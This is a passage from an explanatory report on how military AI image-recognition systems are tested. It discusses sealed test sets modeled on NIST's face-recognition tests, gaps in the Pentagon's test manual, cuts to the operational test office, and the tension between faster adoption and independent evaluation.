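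$$a + z_k\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

on average, where n_eff is the effective sample size and z_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 versions, z_k is about 1.87. If true accuracy is 80% and the test has an effective sample size of 65, like the 2,000 images from 20 sorties, the best version will score about 89%. With 10,000 independent images it would score less than 81%. Versions of one detector share many errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but small military test sets are clearly more exposed to it than large civilian ones.

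The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run sealed tests of face recognition for years. Developers send it compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers against visa, police and other photographs that the developers never receive. NIST limits how often each developer can submit, because every score reveals a little about the test. It publishes the results under the developers' names.

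In 2019 NIST reported on 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such large difference between Asian and white faces. NIST suggested that training data might be the reason, though it had not tested this. The sealed test revealed this gap, and a clue to its cause, even though NIST had not seen any developer's training data.

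A defense ministry could copy nearly all of this. A test office could hold the images, run each contractor's software and send the scores to every military service that might buy the software, even if the scores were never made public. Collecting the images would be harder for the ministry than for NIST, which can draw on millions of photographs of people whose identities the government has already recorded.

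A sealed test set can still be unrepresentative. If all the images came from the contractor's home range and none showed snow, sealing them would prevent the contractor from tuning the system to the test, but the score wouldn't measure how well the system works in snow. Secrecy also leaves fewer people to notice wrong labels or backgrounds that reveal the correct label. The test office could reduce that risk by having a separate team relabel a sample of the images and try to predict the labels from the backgrounds alone. It could also release old test sets once they no longer reveal anything sensitive, so that outside researchers could look for flaws that the current sets might share.

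### What the Pentagon's rules ask for

According to Jordan and Sparrow's *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Pentagon manuals set out what programs must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing starts from the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. Developers also change the systems quickly, which makes it even harder to generalize from a particular test. The guidebook therefore advises testers to join a project early, to examine the datasets as well as the model, and to make sure that each requirement is testable. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software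 has a certain property. Such a proof might show that small changes in brightness can't alter a classification, but it can't show that a system will recognize a Russian launcher in winter, because nobody can define mathematically what one looks like.

The operational test manual of December 2024 is more specific about distribution shift. It distinguishes four datasets.

| Dataset | Source | Do developers see it? | Use |
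|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real or synthetic data | Yes | Training the model, never judging operational performance |
| Validation | Same population as the training data | Yes | Tuning the model |
| Test | May be the same population again | Yes | Finding the trained model's capabilities and limits |
| Independent test | Operationally representative, with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples | No | Judging operational performance |

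The independent test set is sealed, like NIST's. The manual also requires operational and live-fire testers to make timely detection of data drift possible, and requires programs to have a plan for noticing changes in the design or environment that call for more testing. Live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the model. Testers must also account for how repeated training on the same data can produce different models, as it did with the tumor detectors. The policy applies even to special access programs, which have tighter secrecy rules than ordinary classified programs.

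The manual has two gaps that could still let a program report a misleading score. It requires the independent set to have "no common instance" with the other three, but neighboring video frames count as different instances, so a program could comply and still split its footage frame by frame. The manual also doesn't require testers to hold out whole vehicles, ranges or sensors.

The manual also doesn't specify how many of the independent examples should be out-of-distribution. The clear-and-snow detector would pass a 90% requirement if a tenth of the set were snowy but score only 77.5% if half were, so its developer would have reason to prefer the first mix. Separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar examples would remove that incentive. The manual suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data and to the operational environment as one way to judge whether a test is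 adequate, but it leaves the choice of measure to the testers.

Britain's rules are more general. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI-enabled systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits, and calls for regular review and testing of those limits as systems learn or move into new contexts. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, followed to put the policy's principles into practice. The phrase "new contexts" covers distribution shift, including a move from desert to jungle, arguably more plainly than the American manual does. But the principles don't prescribe a sealed dataset, so a British evaluator would have to turn them into a specific test.

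### The warning about copying commercial practice

Some of these duties resemble what carmakers already do when they collect difficult scenes, retrain and test again. But the National Academies committee that studied the Air Force in 2023 concluded that the service could not use commercial tools for this cycle without modifying them. The committee was certain that deployed models would meet conditions absent from their training data, and it knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs for retraining.

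Developers face other problems besides poor connections to forward units. May Casterline, a co-chair of the committee and a data scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Federal News Network that military hardware has extreme limits on size, weight and power. Developers may have to compress a model to fit it on a drone's computer, and the compressed version may make different mistakes, so testers need to score that version. Casterline also said that simulating rare events for military sensors takes specialized modeling that commercial suppliers don't provide.

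The committee warned about tools and infrastructure, not the statistics of testing. Holding out whole domains works the same way for drones as for hospitals, but getting the Air Force to do it consistently is harder. The committee found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and one speaker told it, "We are not classically trained to do this." The few examples the committee knew of, such as Maven, had joined major programs after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process.

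The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) describes the difficulty of setting requirements for a model both by itself and as part of a larger system. It recommends giving one general or senior civilian the authority to change how the whole Department of the Air Force tests AI, because nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had that authority.

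### A smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in testing. The Department of Defense ordered cuts to the office in 2025, arguing in its memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* that redundant and non-essential work there was slowing delivery of the best systems to troops. It expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

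The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its breakdown adds up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. In a letter to the defense secretary, Sen. Elizabeth Warren and Rep. Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, cite a starting figure of 126 from the same audit. By either count, the office lost most of its posts within weeks and had regained some by January.

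GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee programs. Staff had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know. The end of a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that stores the Pentagon's raw test data, disrupted access to those data for about two months. Staff also lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified work, a serious loss when outsiders can't do the checking themselves.

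The staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The size of the added risk is unknown, because the staff have an interest in a larger office and undocumented shortfalls are hard to count. The losses of expertise and data access are more concrete.

The office's coverage has also shrunk. Warren and Norcross (2026) report that by February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses for rapid prototyping and fielding. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services might use this route to avoid some tests. The AI manual still applies to programs the director does not oversee, but the director approves exceptions only for programs on the oversight list.

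The Pentagon said it removed the office's annual reports from its website for security reasons. But the files were still on the site on August 17, with no links to them, according to POGO, a watchdog group that reposted them. The removal therefore made the reports harder for ordinary readers to find but did not keep them from a determined adversary. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted annual report. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress also meant the public to have one.

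### The push for faster adoption

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that are not set by statute. The operational test manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. A presidential memorandum in June called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

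There is a good argument for testing perception models quickly. When Maven's detection scores collapsed in Ukraine, a test lasting several months would have left operators with a nearly useless model. Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former AI center, said wartime updates may have to come within hours or days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He suggested training people in ordinary units to test the updates. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the Pentagon could get bogged down by treating office software like a weapon.

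How much testing an update needs depends partly on how bad the current model is. In an invented example, a retrained model has a 10% chance of being faulty and finding only 10% of vehicles, and otherwise finds 60%. It will find 55% on average, so a unit whose current model finds 20% should probably install it at once. But if the current model finds 75% and a sound update would find 80%, the same risk of a fault brings the update's average down to 73%, and it makes sense to test first. This calculation counts only missed vehicles. If a false detection could lead to a strike on civilians, even the unit with the weaker model should test for false alarms before using the update to choose targets.

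Shanahan also warned that the race with China could lead the Pentagon to do too little testing, and that systems would then fail on the battlefield. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers were worth removing, but they argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May it increased the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. The June memorandum calls for reliable AI but names no office to ensure it and provides no money for it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

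Kane and Chaudhry focus mainly on generative models, which write text and answer questions, and the 30-day rule doesn't cover a specialized tank detector. But many frontier models also interpret images. An analyst who asks one to find launchers in a drone photograph is using it as a perception system, yet the operational test manual, as issued in 2024, excludes generative AI.

The military can field updates faster and still test them independently if the tests are ready before each update arrives. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, but had carried out none by the following August, according to Warren and Norcross. With a sealed image set and an automated scoring program, a test office could check a retrained detector overnight. People would still have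 to add images of new snow scenes, welded cages and paint schemes, and check the labels.
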